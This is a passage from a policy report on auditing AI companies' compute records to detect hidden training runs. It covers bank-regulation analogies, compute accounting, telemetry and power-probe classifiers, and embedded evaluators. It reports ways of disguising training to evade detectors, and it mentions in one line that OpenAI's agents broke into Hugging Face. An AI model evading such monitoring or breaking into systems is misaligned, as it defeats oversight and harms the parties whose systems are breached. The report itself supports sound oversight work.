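Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on laws that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. They note that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Likewise, a duty to keep logs of in-house computing might achieve little until a regulator asked to see some and punished a company that couldn't produce them.

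Customers responded to the bank rules by "structuring", or splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay below the $10,000 daily reporting limit. Congress eventually made this a crime. A developer could split a training run into small jobs for the same reason. But ordinary restarts also split runs, as in the invented run with 40 log entries, so the number of entries would be poor evidence of intent.

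Banks must keep records when they trade with their own money, and supervisors can inspect those records even though no customer placed an order. This is a good answer to the objection that a company's internal activity is too private to regulate. It is a less complete answer to the question of whether the records can be trusted. When a bank buys a bond, the seller also has a record of the sale, but when a laboratory trains a model on its own company's chips, there is no seller to keep a second record. That training is more like a transfer between two departments of the same bank.

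Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who traded for it in Singapore, hid huge losses in an account meant for errors. He could hide them partly because he also supervised the staff who settled and recorded the trades. Banks now take care to separate these jobs. An AI company could similarly make sure that the head of a laboratory had no authority over the people who kept the scheduler's records, and that any change to an old entry left a trace. These controls would help protect the company from a dishonest manager, but they would not stop the company itself from deceiving the public.

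Heim and colleagues draw a different comparison, between in-house computing and corporations that run their own banks. American law limits how much a bank can lend to its affiliates and generally requires terms at least as favorable to the bank as those it would offer an outsider. Supervisors can therefore compare an internal loan with ordinary ones. A similar rule for computing would require the cloud business to document a large internal allocation the same way as a large rental. The rule would suit integrated cloud companies better than Meta, because they have rental contracts to use as a standard.

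Bank supervision also takes a lot of people. Egan and Heim report that the 2024 federal budget gave the agency that polices financial crime $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. Europe's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety. It has far fewer companies to watch, so it might still assign a small team to each of the largest, much as bank supervisors station examiners at the biggest banks.

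A hidden loss at a bank also tends to come out eventually, because the bank has to pay the people it owes. Barings could not meet its obligations, and Leeson's trades became public within days. A hidden training run creates no debt that would expose it. Once the company has paid for the chips and electricity, it can leave the cost in its research budget and keep using the model.

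## Audits and technical tests of whether compute records are true and complete

Even a hidden training run occupies chips, draws electricity and sends data between machines. An auditor who can observe any of these can compare it with the company's records. Researchers have designed several methods for doing this and tested a few, so far only on small numbers of chips.

An auditor needs separate tests for whether each entry in the compute log is true and whether any entries are missing. To check an entry, such as one recording that 100,000 chips spent a month answering customers' questions, she looks for evidence of what those chips did. She can't find a missing entry this way, because there is nothing in the log to look up. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by working in both directions. They pick items from the ledger and look for them in the warehouse, then pick items in the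 warehouse and look for them in the ledger. An auditor of compute records could likewise pick chips in the data center and check whether the log includes their use.

### Compute accounting step by step

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how compute accounting would work. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets someone verify the registry, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The methods are meant for agreements between countries, but Scher and Thiergart think many of them would also work for domestic regulation.

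Suppose a company has 1 million chips and an auditor examines 30 days.

| Step | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 1 million chips × 720 hours | 720 million |
| Minus declared workloads and idle time, 95% of capacity | 684 million |
| Remainder | 36 million |

The remainder is half of the 72 million chip-hours used by the invented run on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilization, those 36 million chip-hours would provide about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold. But the auditor can't safely assume 40% utilization. At 80%, the remainder would be enough for the whole run.

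A gap of 5% wouldn't prove that anyone had hidden a run, since machines break and logs get lost. But in a fleet this size, even a small percentage gap could conceal a large run. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the month's capacity to rule out a hidden run of that size. Annual totals would be even less helpful, because the fleet supplies 8.76 billion chip-hours over a year and the whole hypothetical run is only 0.8% of that.

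Each line of the calculation needs its own evidence. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, by visiting data centers and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Inspectors of Google's computing capacity would also have to include what Google rents from other companies. Chips that report their own location would make some of these visits unnecessary, but they would need better protection against tampering.

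An integrated cloud company's declared workloads include its customers' jobs, which take about half of Google's computing power for machine learning. Invoices provide evidence of these jobs, and the auditor could ask a few large customers to confirm the invoices. Good customer records therefore make it harder for the company to hide an in-house run by declaring it as a customer's job.

Idle time is harder to check because an idle chip leaves little evidence, but electricity use can help. The missing 36 million chip-hours equal 50,000 chips running nonstop for the month, which would draw about 50 megawatts at one kilowatt per chip. If the company had declared those chips idle, the building's meter should show the discrepancy. The meter would be much less useful if the company had said the chips were answering users' questions, since that work also draws a lot of power.

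### Choosing what to sample

No auditor could investigate every job, so she would have to take a sample. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the standard formula for the chance of finding at least one false record:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number checked)

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a check always detects a false record.

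An auditor is much more likely to find a disguised training run if she samples log entries in proportion to their chip-hours than if she gives every entry an equal chance. Suppose the company has disguised the hypothetical run's 40 entries in a log of a million jobs, roughly a month's worth at Meta's rate. If she picks 3,200 entries with equal chances, she has only a 12% chance of finding at least one of the 40. But the run used 10% of the fleet's chip-hours, so if she samples in proportion to chip-hours, 50 checks give her a 99.5% chance.

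To look for missing entries, an auditor could pick a chip and a moment at random and ask the company which job was running. If 5% of chip-hours have no entry, 60 such random picks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry. Because the company could make up an answer, the auditor also needs a way to check what the chip was actually doing.

| Method | State of development | What an auditor could check |
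|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now, with access | Total capacity |
| Classifying jobs from a GPU's own readings | Tested on machines with up to eight GPUs | Whether a GPU is training a model |
| Classifying jobs with an outside power probe | Tested on one GPU | The same, without relying on the company's readings |
| Fingerprinting network traffic | Design only | Whether the results of an undeclared job left the data center |
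| Chip-level receipts | Proposal only | How much computing went into a model |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Whether a job did what the log says |

### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could roughly classify large workloads with the data they already hold for billing. More precise methods use measurements of the chip's behavior. Training has a distinctive physical pattern because it runs input forward through the model, then works backward through the same calculation to adjust the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

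In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Some runs trained AI models, and others did different work, including answering questions, rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. A classifier, which is software that learned from these runs, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy without access to the code, the training data or the model's weights.

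They also spent five rounds trying to disguise training, improving the classifier after each one. Its accuracy against new kinds of disguise averaged 95.2%, but fell as low as 43% when the evader knew how the classifier worked. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging for detecting frontier runs, which need many chips, but the largest machine in the experiments had only eight.

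The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. If 700,000 chips in the invented fleet were not training, about 21,000 would be falsely flagged at any moment. A training run on 100,000 chips would still stand out if the auditor looked at whole clusters instead of single chips. But she would learn only that the cluster was training something, which is normal at a company that trains its own models and rents chips to others that train theirs. The method would be most useful for checking chips that the company had declared idle or busy with other work.

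These readings are much better evidence about a cloud provider's customers than about the provider itself. The provider can collect them from below the software that a customer controls. When it trains its own model, it controls all the software and could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say their results hold only if hardware protects the readings and signs them before they reach the auditor.

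An auditor could instead measure a chip's electrical current with her own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 GPU and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software sorted the samples into training, running a model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Its performance barely changed when they used only one measurement in 256, so a cheaper instrument might be good enough.

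Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. An improved version of their detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. They chose the rule after seeing the problem, so a new disguise might still evade the detector.

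The four methods of disguising a run also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdown, the invented run would need 100 million to 235 million chip-hours instead of 72 million, which would be harder to hide from compute accounting. However, the experiments used far smaller models, so the slowdown for a frontier run could be quite different.

Someone must also enter the data center to attach the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor the probe on site continuously. An auditor might put probes on a random sample of machines. But the 97% accuracy was measured on one GPU in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a data center full of GPUs.

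Both experiments used only Nvidia GPUs, not the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft design themselves. Rahman and Tajdari found that their classifier worked well on Nvidia GPU models that weren't in its training data, but switching to another company's chip design is a bigger change. Someone would have to repeat the experiments on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips before a regulator could rely on the method at the companies most likely to train in-house.

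*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) covers a case in which an auditor trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in. Delays in calculations and memory access gave some indication of how heavily the GPU was in use. Such measurements might help test a claim that chips were idle, though the paper presents them as a complement to other checks.

In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready to use where the operator cooperates, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. The experiments from June and September have begun to do that.

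### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables instead of the chips. Their method uses hashes, short codes that software calculates from larger pieces of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

One proposal would put a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of all the traffic and send it to the auditor, while the company kept the traffic itself. Later, the auditor could pick some of the hashes and require the company to produce the matching traffic in a secure facility. Software there would check whether the jobs the company declared could have produced that traffic, without showing the traffic to the auditor. The company couldn't rewrite its records afterwards, because the new data wouldn't match the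 old hashes.

With this in place, the company could still train an undeclared model, but it would have difficulty getting the model or anything it produced out of the building unnoticed, so the model would be of little use.

The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But they leave several hard parts to others, including the facility for rerunning jobs, the physical security of the data center, and the search for data centers that a company hasn't declared.

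The design also suits an integrated cloud company less well than a laboratory. It focuses on traffic from language models that answer customers' questions, while a cloud data center also carries its customers' backups, videos and databases. The company would have to store everything the device had hashed for as long as the rules required, and its customers might well object. It could reduce the problem by keeping in-house training in separate clusters.

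A company could use hashes more simply by sending the regulator a hash of that day's job log every night, which would reveal nothing about its research. If an investigator asked for the log a year later, she could calculate the hash again and see whether anyone had changed the file. She still wouldn't know whether the log was accurate when the company wrote it, but the company would have had to falsify it before sending the hash that night.

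### Receipts signed by the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose making the chips themselves produce trustworthy records. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could observe all the data and instructions going in and out. That processor would use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the key.

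The processors in a cluster could combine their statements into a receipt for a whole model, showing, for example, that its training took less than 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or how the company trained the model. In principle, the processors could also certify that nobody had trained a model above the threshold on a particular group of chips. This would address missing entries as well as false ones, but only for chips with the extra processor.

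Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of on-chip metering is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari classifies it as needing more research because no working prototype exists. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have the technology. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

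Google designs its own TPUs, which would create another difficulty. If Google also designed the processor that issued a receipt, the receipt would be another record made by the company under scrutiny. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection and the supply chain to be monitored, so that outsiders don't have to trust the manufacturer.

Other proposals combine several kinds of evidence so that no single method has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, some on the chip, some outside it, and some that depend on people. The options include signed certificates for workloads, taps on network cables, sensors for compute accounting, and whistleblower programs. Scher and Thiergart also think whistleblowers and staff interviews are likely to be effective, and neither requires new hardware.

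### Auditors with access to company records

Most of these technical methods are designed for a company that might be lying about everything. An auditor who can read internal documents and question staff could find many errors without these methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts audit the safety and security practices of whole companies as well as individual models. It explicitly says that auditors should be able to see compute allocation and governance records and interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

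Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend the next level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit of compute records today could therefore find inconsistencies, but it couldn't guarantee that a company hadn't hidden a run. The proposal is also voluntary unless governments or customers insist on it.

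Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, tested how much different resources help an auditor. By "compute" they mean the auditor's own computing power, and they mention logs and documentation only as something future work could add. In an experiment relevant to false records, they used 1,500 small models to test whether an auditor could tell when a developer had reported a model's response to a different question from the one the auditor asked. Access to the model's inner workings made the decisive difference. Job logs are a different kind of evidence, but the result gives reason to doubt that an auditor can make up for poor access by running more tests.

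Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outsiders had after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An audit of a year's computing would need a much larger team and far more time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

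In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

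METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can probably get access to at least some of Anthropic's compute records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said compute information was too commercially sensitive to publish and offered evaluators' access as the alternative. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Those teams may have no reason to use the scheduler or the financial ledger, so METR might have to ask for both.

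Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits. If that includes the number of parameters, METR couldn't estimate a run's FLOP from the model's size and would have to rely on the number of chips and how long they ran. METR could ask to compare Anthropic's figures with invoices from Google and Amazon, which rent Anthropic most of its chips. An evaluator studying one of Google's own runs would have no such invoices.

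OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company's list of what the evaluators may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation but doesn't mention compute records. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

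One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned an undeclared run and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would need records to support the claim, but it could still report the refusal.

The main proposals for this work don't prioritize checking compute records either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and whether models behave as intended. Evaluators could still end up checking compute records under a design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which they try to confirm or disprove a developer's safety claims. If a company claimed that every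 run on more than 10,000 chips had passed a safety review, an evaluator would need the job logs to test that claim.

The integrated cloud companies have made less specific commitments. Google signed the White House accord on AI in September, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doesn't list Microsoft or Amazon among the signatories. Earlier in the year, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The accord concerns safety practices, and the pledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to inspect compute records.

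AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed industry calls for embedded evaluation. It cites posts that include some by Nadella and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but none from Amazon. Such calls are much weaker than the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI have signed with named evaluators. The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This could exclude many large consulting and technology firms from evaluating Google, Microsoft or Amazon, because many of them buy or resell those companies' cloud services.

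An evaluator placed only in Google DeepMind might also see too little. The laboratory's staff could show her their own jobs and quotas, but for compute accounting she would need records for the whole fleet, including totals for cloud customers. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, and Google would probably want a similar restriction. Google could still give her each cluster's total chip-hours, split between customer and in-house use, without naming customers.
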